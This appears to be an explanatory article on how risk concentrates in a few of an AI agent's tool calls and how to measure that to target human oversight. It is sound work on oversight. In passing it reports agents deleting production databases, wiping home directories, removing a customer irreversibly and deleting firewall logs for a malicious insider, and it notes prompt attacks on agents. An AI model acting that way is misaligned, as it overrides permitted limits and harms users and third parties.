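# The concentration of risk in a small share of AI agents' actions, and how to target oversight

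## What does it mean for risk to be concentrated in a few actions?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Most current agents are large language models running in a loop. In each pass through the loop, the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through one of its tools and observes the outcome (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, 2026). Each use of a tool is one action, also called a tool call. Most studies of agents count tool calls, partly for practical reasons. For example, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analyses tool calls one at a time because the company cannot reliably link its customers' separate requests into whole sessions.

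An AI agent can take hundreds of actions to complete a single task. Most of them, such as reading a file, running a search or repeating a test, do little, but a few can do serious damage. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted production databases (the live databases a business runs on) or wiped home directories with single tool calls. If most of the danger comes from a small number of such actions, it makes sense for the people who oversee agents to find those actions and worry less about the rest.

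Reviewers have to choose which actions to check because agents act faster than people can read. Reid and colleagues note that reviewers who work at human pace fall behind. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes that one person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, so oversight becomes a matter of allocating attention. Suppose a reviewer has one hour for 1,000 actions. Dividing the hour equally gives each action 3.6 seconds, which is hardly enough to read a database command, let alone judge whether it is the right one. If the reviewer looks at only eight actions, each gets seven and a half minutes, and the other 992 get nothing. Whether that is a good choice depends on how much harm the 992 can do.

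### Expected harm, blast radius and irreversibility

The expected harm of an action is the probability that it goes wrong multiplied by the loss if it does. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of why the probability alone is not enough. A read-only search and an irreversible transfer may both have a 20% chance of error. If a failed search wastes $1 and a wrong transfer loses $10,000, their expected harms are 20 cents and $2,000. The expected harm of a group of actions is the sum of their individual expected harms, even when their errors are related, so we can total the expected harm of a day's work and calculate each group's share. Risk exposure is expected harm before any oversight. Concentration is the degree to which a small share of actions accounts for a large share of total risk exposure.

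The loss has parts of its own. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula from banking, where the expected loss on a loan is the probability of default times the fraction lost times the amount at stake. For an agent they write

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius.

Blast radius is how many people, systems or records one wrong action can affect. An email with a wrong price is a nuisance if it goes to one customer, but may be a legal problem if it goes to 40,000. Nagaraj and Lee add that this exposure should be measured for an agent under attack, when an intruder can activate permissions that the agent holds but never uses.

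Severity in their scheme depends on recovery. It is the damage times (1 − ψ), where ψ is the chance that someone detects the error in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it after detection. Suppose two errors would each do $1,000 of damage if left uncorrected, and staff have a 90% chance of noticing each one in time. The first is a bad edit to a customer record, which staff can restore in 95% of the cases they notice, so ψ is 0.855 and the expected loss is $145. The second is a payment to the wrong account, which staff can recover in only 5% of the cases they notice, so ψ is 0.045 and the expected loss is $955.

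An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can reasonably undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to production databases and the release of code to live systems. Irreversible actions can be small. In one case, an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted and could not reverse the removal, according to a notice by the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, reported in GovTech Review (*ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*). *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, therefore gives separate scores for the intensity of the harm (a transfer of $500 or of $500,000), the number of people, files or services affected, and how far the victim can recover. Reversibility also comes in degrees. Zhang and colleagues sort actions into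 read-only, reversible, compensable and irreversible; a compensable action is roughly one that a second action can make up for, as a refund makes up for an overcharge.

### The 1,000-action example

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent carries out 1,000 actions, each with a 1% chance of going wrong. Of these, 992 are routine, and a mistake in one costs $5, perhaps because someone has to restore a file. The other eight are irreversible, such as payments to suppliers, and a mistake in one costs $50,000.

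| | Actions | Expected errors | Loss per error | Expected harm | Share of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 992 | 9.92 | $5 | $49.60 | 1.2% |
| Irreversible | 8 | 0.08 | $50,000 | $4,000.00 | 98.8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.00 | | $4,049.60 | 100% |

So 0.8% of the actions account for 98.8% of the expected harm. But only 0.08 of the ten expected errors are in the eight payments, so counting errors would make the payments look unimportant. If the errors are independent, all eight payments go through correctly in about 92% of such batches (0.99 to the eighth power). A team that ran one batch and logged its errors would therefore most likely see around ten errors costing about $50 in total, and might reasonably decide to reduce the $5 errors. Halving those would prevent about five errors and save $24.80 per batch, while halving the payment errors would prevent only one error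 in every 25 batches but save an average of $2,000 per batch.

Averages mislead in the same way. In the example, the expected harm averages $4.05 per action, but it is five cents for a routine action and $500 for a payment. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) argues that, for agents generally, an overall average can hide rare and extreme failures because most steps are safe and cause almost no harm. Real losses also come in more than two sizes. They may have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total, and a short record of past errors is then an even worse guide.

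If a routine error costs $500 instead of $5, because each bad edit takes a day to find and fix, the 992 routine actions carry $4,960 of expected loss and the eight payments still carry $4,000. The payments' share falls to 45%. They are still rare and irreversible, and an error in one costs a hundred times as much as a routine error, but more than half of the risk now comes from routine actions. The two groups carry equal risk when a routine error costs about $403.

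Failure rates matter just as much. If the routine loss is $5 again but the payments go wrong once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100, perhaps because the agent copies account numbers from a verified list, their expected harm drops to $40, which is again 45% of the total. But the most damaging actions may also be the most likely to go wrong, because an attacker who gains control of this agent will target the payments. Nagaraj and Lee regard a deliberate attacker as the main source of extreme losses from agents.

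So the existence of rare high-impact actions is not enough to show that risk is concentrated. Concentration also depends on the losses from routine actions and on how often each kind of action fails. If a routine error costs $500, there is still a good case for reviewing the payments first, since the expected harm is $500 per payment and $5 per routine action, but there is no longer a case for ignoring the routine actions.

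### The forms of oversight

Oversight is any way that people or software prevent, approve, watch or check an agent's actions. Its main forms take effect at different times, so they can reduce different parts of expected harm.

Of the possible controls, removing a permission takes effect earliest. An agent without access to the payment system cannot send a wrong payment, though it cannot send correct ones either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber-security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs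 because its permissions allow it to.

Requiring approval before an action lowers the probability of error while leaving the agent's permission in place. A person, or a classifier (software that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect), examines the proposed action and either allows or stops it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes arrangements ranging from a person approving everything, to approval at significant steps or only at critical ones, to no approval with a possible audit later. Escalation means sending an action to a person or to a more careful check instead of letting it proceed.

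Monitoring an agent while it works can limit the damage from an error that has already begun. For example, someone who sees an agent deleting files by mistake can stop it after the tenth file. Monitoring helps little when a single call causes the whole loss.

Reviewing an action afterwards, usually from logs, can only reduce harm that is still recoverable. In the formula for severity, review raises the chance of detecting an error. If the chance of repair is zero, ψ stays at zero however good the detection is, so review can't reduce the harm from that action, though it may prevent the next one like it. Timing also matters for approval requests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only after taking an irreversible action is just notifying the person, who can no longer control the outcome.

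Whether a person approves an agent's actions is therefore a poor guide to how risky a deployment is. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) compares a fully autonomous agent that can only read data with an assistant that drafts wire transfers for a person to approve in one click. The autonomous agent is safer, judged by the actions available to each, although access to sensitive data can raise its risk considerably.

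### Four claims that need separate evidence

The case for focusing oversight on a few actions depends on four claims that people often conflate: risky actions are rare, they account for most of the risk, someone can recognise them in advance, and reviewing them reduces harm. Each of the first three can be true even if the next is false.

Researchers can measure how rare a type of action is by sampling actions, labeling each by what it could do, and reporting the proportions. Anthropic did this and found that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Because this figure doesn't include how often actions fail or how much is lost when they do, it is consistent with both the version of the example in which the rare actions account for 98.8% of the harm and the version in which they account for 45%.

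Showing that rare actions carry most of the risk requires failure rates and losses for both the rare actions and the routine ones, which people have little reason to investigate. Simulations can supply these numbers. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a few kinds of behaviour contributed most of the risk behind extreme events in its simulations. Records from real deployments are much scarcer. Insurers would be the natural source, but Xu and colleagues note that closed claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist. Nagaraj and Lee add that past rates are weak evidence about future ones, because harmful actions are so infrequent and attackers adapt so readily. They also argue that there is no defensible way to convert an exposed customer record or a breach of regulations into dollars. Any conversion rate is therefore a value judgement, and the share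 of risk in the top few actions depends on it.

In the example, every action arrives with a label, so the reviewer knows in advance which ones are dangerous. In practice, the name of the tool may not be enough to tell. Xu and colleagues observe that the same write action can be harmless for one customer, costly for a software company and catastrophic in a financial workflow. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, goes further and denies that there is a ground truth about which actions are risky, since reviewers judge differently. Any check will make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. A check that misses two of the eight payments leaves $1,000 of expected harm untouched. One that catches all eight but has a false alarm rate of 5% also stops about 50 routine actions, which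 cuts the reviewer's time per action from seven and a half minutes to about one. Evidence on whether dangerous actions can be recognized in advance has to come from labels that someone assigned before knowing the outcome.

Finally, reviewing the right actions may still not help. A reviewer who catches half of the errors among the eight payments removes $2,000 of expected harm, but one who approves everything removes none. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests accumulate, pushes reviewers toward approving everything. Measuring the benefit of review requires comparing outcomes with and without it, which Zhang and colleagues did not attempt. They tested rules for allocating scrutiny in a simulation, where they explicitly assumed that human approval lets through only 4% of the errors it examines. Their results can be used to compare allocation rules, but how many errors a real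 reviewer would catch remains an open question.

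## How is the concentration of risk measured?

Measuring concentration takes two steps. The first is to estimate the expected harm of each action, or at least to rank the actions by harm. The second is to describe how unevenly the total expected harm is spread across the actions. Most of the difficulty lies in the estimates, because the formulas for concentration produce a result even when the estimates are poor.

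### Estimating the harm of a single action

Nagaraj and Lee's product of probability, severity and blast radius is based on a banking formula for expected loss. If a bank has lent $100,000 to a firm with a 2% chance of default and would recover 60% of the money after a default, its expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × $100,000 = $800. For an agent, the probability of a harmful action replaces the probability of default, severity (the damage that nobody can repair) replaces the unrecovered 40%, and the blast radius replaces the amount owed. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of emailing a wrong price to a list of 2,000 people, and the mistake would cost $3 per recipient after corrections, the expected harm is 0.005 × $3 × 2,000 = $30.

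The probability in Nagaraj and Lee's formula covers a whole session. If each step has a chance h of causing harm, and the agent takes n steps before anyone reviews its work, the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^n. With h at 1%, that is 11.4% for 12 steps and 21.4% for 24. Doubling the steps therefore slightly less than doubles the probability, although Nagaraj and Lee describe the growth as faster than proportional. For a single action, n is 1 and the probability is h.

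The three factors may rise together, in which case multiplying their averages underestimates the expected harm. Suppose an agent makes the same number of payments every day. On 99 days out of 100, 0.5% of the payments go wrong and each error costs $50,000. On the remaining day, an attacker controls the agent, half of the payments go wrong and each error costs $500,000. Averaged over the days, the error rate is about 1% and the cost per error is $54,500, which gives an expected harm of about $540 per payment. The true figure is about $2,750, because the high error rate and the high cost fall on the same day.

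Banks call it wrong-way risk when the likelihood and the size of a loss rise together. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions, 3% of them under attack. An attack raised the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.4% to 18%, cut the chance of recovery from 85% to 25% and multiplied the blast radius by 2.5. Multiplying the averages of these factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the average loss in the simulation was $1,775. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% were under attack. The parameters are illustrative, so the twofold gap is not an estimate for real agents. But if attacks worsen all three factors, multiplying their averages will still underestimate the loss.

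### Ratings instead of dollars

Many organisations have no loss figures for their agents, so they use ratings. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for AI agents at financial institutions that combines impact with autonomy:

R = α(I × A) + (1 − α)T, with α = 0.6.

I is the impact, from 1 for an agent that only retrieves information to 10 for one that can write directly to a trading system without a person's confirmation. A is the autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T is a score for the agent's tools. Each read-only tool adds 0.5 or 1 point, each tool that makes reversible changes adds 2.5 and each tool that makes irreversible changes adds 5, up to 20. The highest possible R is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 go into the top risk tier, and agents below 15.2 into the lowest.

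An agent that executes trades, with I = 10, A = 5 and T = 13, scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2. The cap and the weights are meant to stop harmless tools from adding up to a high score. One agent in the paper's example inventory only indexes documents but has 60 read-only tools. Adding its tool points to I × A would give 32, of which only 2 come from impact and autonomy. The weighted formula gives 9.2, which is in the lowest tier.

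This may be a reasonable way to decide which agents need the most thorough testing, but it can't measure concentration among actions, since all of an agent's actions share one score. In the 1,000-action example, the 992 routine actions and the eight payments would get the same score. The score also combines risk with oversight. If a person approved every trade, the trading agent's autonomy would fall to 1 and its score to 11.2, which is in the lowest tier. That is only right if approval removes most of the danger, and a reviewer with approval fatigue may remove very little of it.

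Rating each action separately would solve the problem of the shared score, but the ratings would still be ordinal, meaning that they rank impacts without showing how much worse one is than another. An impact of 8 is worse than an impact of 4, but it could be 10% worse or a thousand times worse. Anyone who adds or averages the ratings is assuming that the steps between them are equal.

Suppose a rater in the example gives each of the 992 routine actions the lowest impact rating, 1, and each of the 8 payments the highest, 10. The payments then account for 80 of the 1,072 total points, or 7.5%, although they account for 98.8% of the expected harm. The rater has used the scale correctly, but a scale from 1 to 10 cannot represent one loss that is 10,000 times larger than another.

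Adding ratings can also give the less harmful of two groups of actions the higher total. Five actions rated 4 add up to 20, and two actions rated 8 add up to 16. If a 4 stands for a loss of $100 and an 8 for a loss of $10,000, the five actions would lose $500 and the two would lose $20,000.

Risk analysts have long made this complaint about risk matrices, tables that turn a rating for frequency and a rating for severity into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that the matrices were popular in fields from terrorism risk analysis to highway construction, but little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the ratings with ranges of actual quantities and probability distributions.

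The ranges can be wide. Suppose the rater in the example knows only that a routine error costs between $1 and $10 and a payment error between $10,000 and $100,000, with the same 1% error rate for both. The payments' share of expected harm is then between 89% and 99.9%. Very rough dollar figures are therefore enough to show that payments account for most of the expected harm, which even a precise rating from 1 to 10 can't show.

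Some schemes for agents still add ratings. *SkillVetBench* (2026) scores agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and tools, by adding five weighted ratings from 0 to 3 and dividing by 2.7 to get a score out of 10. *SkillVetBench* uses the score mainly for ranking and triage, and reports that the order stays stable when the weights vary. This check is useful, but it doesn't test the assumption that going from 2 to 3 is as serious as going from 0 to 1. *AURA-Eval* keeps its dimensions separate. For example, leaking the same passwords to one person or to a thousand gets the same intensity rating but different scale ratings.

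Another option is to use only the order of the severity levels. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades each test of an agent by the worst action the agent carried out, on seven levels. An irreversible action that affects only the user is level 3, an effect on an outsider or on shared data is level 4, and giving someone new access rights is level 5. Level 6 is a chain of harmful actions that get worse. The levels are never added together, so the size of the steps between them does not matter.

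Owiredu-Ashley applied the scale to attacks on agents in a simulated office with email, calendar and file storage. One defence, which marks off untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40% of tests. But the number of tests that reached level 5 or 6 rose from one to three. With so few cases the increase may be chance, but it shows how attacks can succeed less often while the worst outcomes become more common. The order of the levels is also a judgement, even where raters agree on how to classify particular actions. Inviting a stranger to a calendar event would be level 4, which is higher than deleting the only copy of a user's thesis, at level 3.

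### Top shares, the Lorenz curve and the Gini index

If each action has an expected harm in dollars, the simplest measure of concentration is the share of total expected harm that comes from the x% of actions with the highest expected harm. In the example, the top 0.8% of actions account for 98.8% of the total. This measure is easy to use for oversight because x can be set to the share of actions that reviewers have time to check.

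The Lorenz curve shows the shares for every x at once. It orders the actions from least to most harmful and plots, for each fraction p, the share L(p) of total expected harm that comes from the least harmful fraction p of actions. If all actions carried the same expected harm, the curve would be a straight diagonal, with half of the actions accounting for half of the harm. In the example, the curve reaches only 1.2% after 99.2% of the actions, then climbs almost vertically to 100%.

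The Gini index, which economists use mostly for incomes, reduces the curve to one number:

G = 1 − 2 × (area under the Lorenz curve).

The measure is 0 if every action carries the same expected harm and close to 1 if one action out of many carries all of it. If there are two groups of actions, and every action within a group carries the same expected harm, the measure equals the riskier group's share of the harm minus its share of the actions. In the example, that is 0.988 − 0.008 = 0.98. If a routine error costs $500 instead of $5, it is 0.446 − 0.008, or about 0.44.

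Two distributions of harm can have the same Gini index but differ greatly in the share that comes from the most harmful actions. The index would also be 0.44 if 56% of the actions shared all of the harm equally and the other 44% carried none. Reviewing the top 0.8% of actions would then cover only 1.4% of the harm, compared with 45% in the version with $500 errors. The top shares, or the whole curve, are therefore more useful than the Gini index for deciding what to review.

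The Gini index and the top share don't depend on the total amount of harm. Suppose routine errors cost $5 again but payments fail only once in 10,000 times. The Gini index and every share are then the same as with $500 routine errors, but the expected harm of the batch is $89.60 instead of $8,960. Whether to pay for any review at all depends on that total.

The measured concentration also depends on which actions a company pools. In the example, a company that analysed each tool separately would find no concentration, because the top 0.8% of routine actions account for 0.8% of the harm from routine actions, and harm is spread just as evenly among the payments. The concentration appears only when the company pools the two groups. In *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, Taleb and Douady (2014) prove a general version of this result, that on average the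 top share in pooled data is at least as high as the weighted average of the top shares in its parts.

### Expected shortfall

Top shares and the Gini index describe how expected harm varies between actions. A company may also want to know how bad a bad day can be. Expected shortfall at the 95% level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Nagaraj and Lee give the standard formula,

ES_τ = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ VaR_u du, integrated from τ to 1,

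where τ is the level, for instance 0.95, and VaR_u, the value at risk, is the loss that a fraction u of cases do not exceed.

If errors are independent, at least one payment fails in 7.7% of the batches in the example. The worst 5% of batches therefore all contain a failed payment, and a few contain two or more. The expected shortfall at the 95% level, which is the average loss in those batches, is about $52,800, or 13 times the overall average of $4,050. Value at risk changes much more with the chosen level. It is $85 at the 90% level, because fewer than 10% of batches contain a failed payment, and over $50,000 at the 95% level. Expected shortfall at the 90% level is still about $40,100, because it averages over the worst 10% of batches, including those with failed payments.

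| Version of the example | Total expected harm | Payments' share | Gini index | Expected shortfall (95%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | $4,050 | 98.8% | 0.98 | $52,800 |
| Routine errors cost $500 | $8,960 | 44.6% | 0.44 | $58,600 |
| Payments fail once in 10,000 times | $90 | 44.6% | 0.44 | $880 |

Raising the cost of a routine error to $500 more than doubles the expected harm and cuts the Gini index by more than half, but it raises the expected shortfall by only 11%, because the worst batches are still the ones with a failed payment. A company that can absorb steady losses but not a sudden large one may still have good reason to concentrate oversight on the payments, even though they account for less than half of the expected harm.

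Several recent works on agents use measures of this kind instead of averages. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* uses spectral risk measures, a family that includes expected shortfall and can weight losses more heavily the worse they are. *TAP* (2026), a method for training agents, assumes that users' dislike of a loss grows faster than its size, so one loss of $50,000 counts for more than 10,000 losses of $5. Its test set has 1,295 tasks in which the user's request is harmless, but there is a small chance that a hidden hazard makes the direct way of carrying it out catastrophic.

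It is less clear how often the average and the tail give different results in practice. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored eleven language models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts, and report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. But their own figures give almost the same ranking by expected shortfall as by average score, with only two adjacent models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changing places. The scores also rate text instead of actions, and the paper treats them as ordinal, so averaging the worst 5% of them has the same problem as adding impact ratings.

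### What a heavy tail does to the shares

The example is unrealistically simple because it has only two sizes of loss. A common model for losses of many sizes is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss greater than x is (θ/x)^α. Here θ is the smallest possible loss, and the exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. With α = 1, a loss ten times larger is ten times rarer, and with α = 2 it is a hundred times rarer. A lower α gives a heavier tail.

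If the expected harm of actions follows this distribution with α above 1, the top fraction q of actions accounts for a share q^(1−1/α) of the total expected harm. Taleb and Douady derive this formula.

| α | Share held by the top 0.8% | Share held by the top 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 64% | 86% |
| 1.16 | 51% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 58% |
| 2 | 9% | 45% |

A Pareto distribution with an α of 1.16 gives the familiar rule that 20% of cases account for 80% of the total. The top 0.8% of cases then account for only about half, compared with 98.8% in the example. Reaching 98.8% would require an α of about 1.003. The example is so concentrated because there is a wide gap in risk between its two groups, with no medium-risk actions. An agent with many medium-risk actions, such as edits to shared documents or small refunds, could have a heavy-tailed risk distribution and still have a large part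 of its risk outside the top 1% of actions.

The exponent matters a great deal, but there are no good estimates of it for agents. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates for other kinds of loss. One study of operational losses at banks (from errors, fraud and failed systems) found exponents between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight business lines, with six below 1. Estimates for losses from cyber incidents are between 0.6 and 0.7.

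At an exponent of 1 or less, the mean of the distribution is infinite, so expected harm has no finite value. The formula for shares also fails. With α = 0.7, it would give the top 0.8% nearly eight times the total. Since no company can lose an infinite amount, one remedy is to cap the losses, but Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or misleading results. The result depends on the cap, which represents a worst case that nobody has observed. With α = 0.7 and a smallest loss of $5, the top 0.8% account for 84% of the total if the cap is $500,000, and 96% if it is $50 million. The average loss is four times as high with the larger cap.

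These exponents describe banks' and insurers' losses, and they may not apply to the expected harm of an agent's actions. Still, they make it risky to assume without evidence that the tail is light.

### Why loss records mislead

A short record of past losses is nearly useless for estimating concentration, because it can either miss the concentration or exaggerate it. In 92% of the batches in the example, none of the eight payments fails, so payments account for none of the recorded losses. In almost all of the others, one payment fails and the payments' share is about 99.9%. No batch shows the true share of 98.8%. If routine errors cost $500, the payments' share in a batch with one failed payment is around 91%, twice the true 45%.

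Lengthening the record improves the estimate slowly. It takes 38 batches, or 38,000 actions, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failed payment. Estimating the failure rate to within about 20% takes roughly 25 failures, which means over 300 batches. The agent would also have to stay the same throughout, but its developer may replace the underlying model several times in that period.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After ten batches without a failed payment, the data are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of 3.7% per payment. At that rate, the expected harm from payments would be $14,700 per batch, more than three times the figure in the example. Auditing a sample of the actions that seemed to go well can reveal errors the record missed, but if failures are rare, there will still be few to find.

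When losses are heavy-tailed, the share measured from a sample tends to be too low, even in large samples. Taleb and Douady simulated a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, in which the top 1% hold 66% of the total. The measured share averaged 41% in samples of 1,000 observations and 61% in samples of 100 million. The bias arises because a share cannot exceed 100%, so an exceptionally large loss can raise the measured share only a little, while samples without one show a much lower share. Taleb and Douady recommend estimating the exponent α first and calculating the share from it. But the standard estimator that Chen and Wang describe uses only the largest 1–5% of losses, so a log of 1,000 errors provides only 10 to 50 useful observations.

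A more basic problem, which more data would not solve, is that realised losses are concentrated even when risk isn't. Suppose all 1,000 actions were identical, each with a 1% chance of losing $5. Their expected harms would be equal, so the Gini index of expected harm would be 0. But about ten of the actions would fail and account for all of the losses, so the Gini index of recorded losses would be about 0.99. A reviewer could not have targeted those ten, because nothing distinguished them beforehand. To measure concentration that can guide oversight, the analyst has to average losses over types of action that a reviewer could tell apart in advance.

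### Concentration among recorded incidents

Two related works apply Lorenz and Gini methods to public databases of AI incidents, which are much larger than any one company's record. Both start from ordinal ratings because the databases rarely contain dollar figures.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Lorenz curve to ranks. It puts M levels of severity in order, plots each level's rank divided by M against the cumulative share of cases, and calls the area under the curve AIH. This area equals (average rank − 1/2)/M, so it assumes equal steps between levels, although the paper presents it as a measure of concentration that needs only their order. AIH is also highest when every case is at the top level, where there is no inequality.

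They applied AIH to 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository. The levels were nine groups of victims, which they ranked for illustration from artists and content creators at the bottom to the general public at the top. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harms lowest, at 0.51. The ranking of harms hardly changed when they swapped a few groups at random. But when they allowed any order of the groups, the score for political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The result depends heavily on ranking harm to the general public as the most severe.

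*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extends the approach to several dimensions of harm. A Lorenz zonoid is a Lorenz curve for cases with more than one quantity. For every subset of the cases, it records the subset's share of the cases and its share of each total. In the paper's example of five cases, the largest makes up a fifth of the cases, 7/19 of the first quantity and 9/29 of the second. This could be useful for agents because an analyst could measure how concentrated dollars and exposed customer records are together, without deciding what a record is worth in dollars.

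Giudici and colleagues use the 1,498 incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker as of June 2026. Each incident is rated from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. To avoid adding ratings, they count the incidents at each level from 1 to 5 and calculate multidimensional Gini indices for these counts. On one of their two main indices, environmental harm ranks first at 0.461, followed by infrastructure (0.459), property (0.450), physical harm (0.438) and harm to democracy (0.420). Malicious content ranks last at 0.359. The other main index has the same top five.

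The index measures how unevenly the incidents are distributed over the five levels, regardless of which levels they are, so this list does not rank priorities. The index would reach its maximum of 0.462 if every incident had the same rating for all three pathways, and environmental harm is close to that. Environmental harm heads the list because nearly all of the incidents have the lowest positive rating for it. Its AIH for direct harm is 0.2499, the lowest of the ten, and would be 0.25 if every incident had a rating of 1. Malicious content, which is last on the list, has the highest AIH for direct harm. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high index does not by itself indicate greater severity, but they still suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination, which the ratings do little to support.

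Even a better index would measure concentration among incidents, not among actions, if it were calculated from an incident database. Such a database contains no harmless actions, so it can't be used to calculate what share of all actions are harmful. It also leaves out harms that nobody noticed or reported. Suppose a database covered 1,000 batches of the example and included only losses above $10,000. It would contain about 80 failed payments of $50,000 each. Their Gini index would be 0 because the losses are equal, while the index for the million actions in those batches is 0.98.

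Many incidents in the MIT tracker do not involve agents. The largest group, with 567 cases, concerns malicious actors, and another 243 cases concern discrimination and toxic content. To measure concentration among agents' actions, researchers need a sample of all actions, including harmless ones, with an estimate of probability and loss for each type. Anthropic's sample of tool calls includes harmless actions, but its risk scores come from a language model and are not estimates of loss.

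## What do data on deployed AI agents show?

Two large studies from early 2026 looked at ordinary agent activity instead of incidents. Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 tools that agents can use. Their results suggest that high-impact actions are a small part of what agents do. Neither study recorded outcomes, so the results don't show what share of the harm comes from those actions. A few later studies do record outcomes, mostly for coding agents.

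### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which customers' software uses its models. Its language model, Claude, read each call with its context, such as the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. Claude had no fixed criteria for each level, so Anthropic uses the scores to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

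Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, and Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73% of the calls, a person appeared to be involved in some way.

Anthropic also grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. These are some of the clusters with unusually high averages for risk or autonomy:

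| Cluster | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding code that steals API keys in ordinary-looking features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
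| Monitoring the health of computer systems | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most clusters had low risk scores, but their autonomy scores varied much more. Few clusters combined high risk with high autonomy, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest were security tests rather than real attacks.

### Where oversight is thin

A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

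The true levels of human involvement are probably lower. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, the labels saying nobody was involved were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled a person as involved when nobody was. For example, a transcript may contain a user's message only because the agent is moderating it. A person who was involved in a conversation also may not have examined the particular call.

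Complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous. Writing a compiler may take thousands of steps that anyone can undo, while a refund is simple but may be final. To find out whether risky actions get little oversight, we would need to know how often people are involved in irreversible calls, which can't be worked out from the published totals. If people were involved in these calls as often as in others, about two calls in 1,000 would be irreversible with nobody involved. But the totals are also consistent with people being involved in all eight of the irreversible calls per 1,000, or in none of them.

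Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supervise it differently as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they are switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

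None of the five most common reasons people give for interrupting Claude is specifically about a risky action. The most common are that they wanted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%) and that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage.

Long stretches of unsupervised work are still rare, though they are getting longer. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

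### How reliable is the 0.8% figure?

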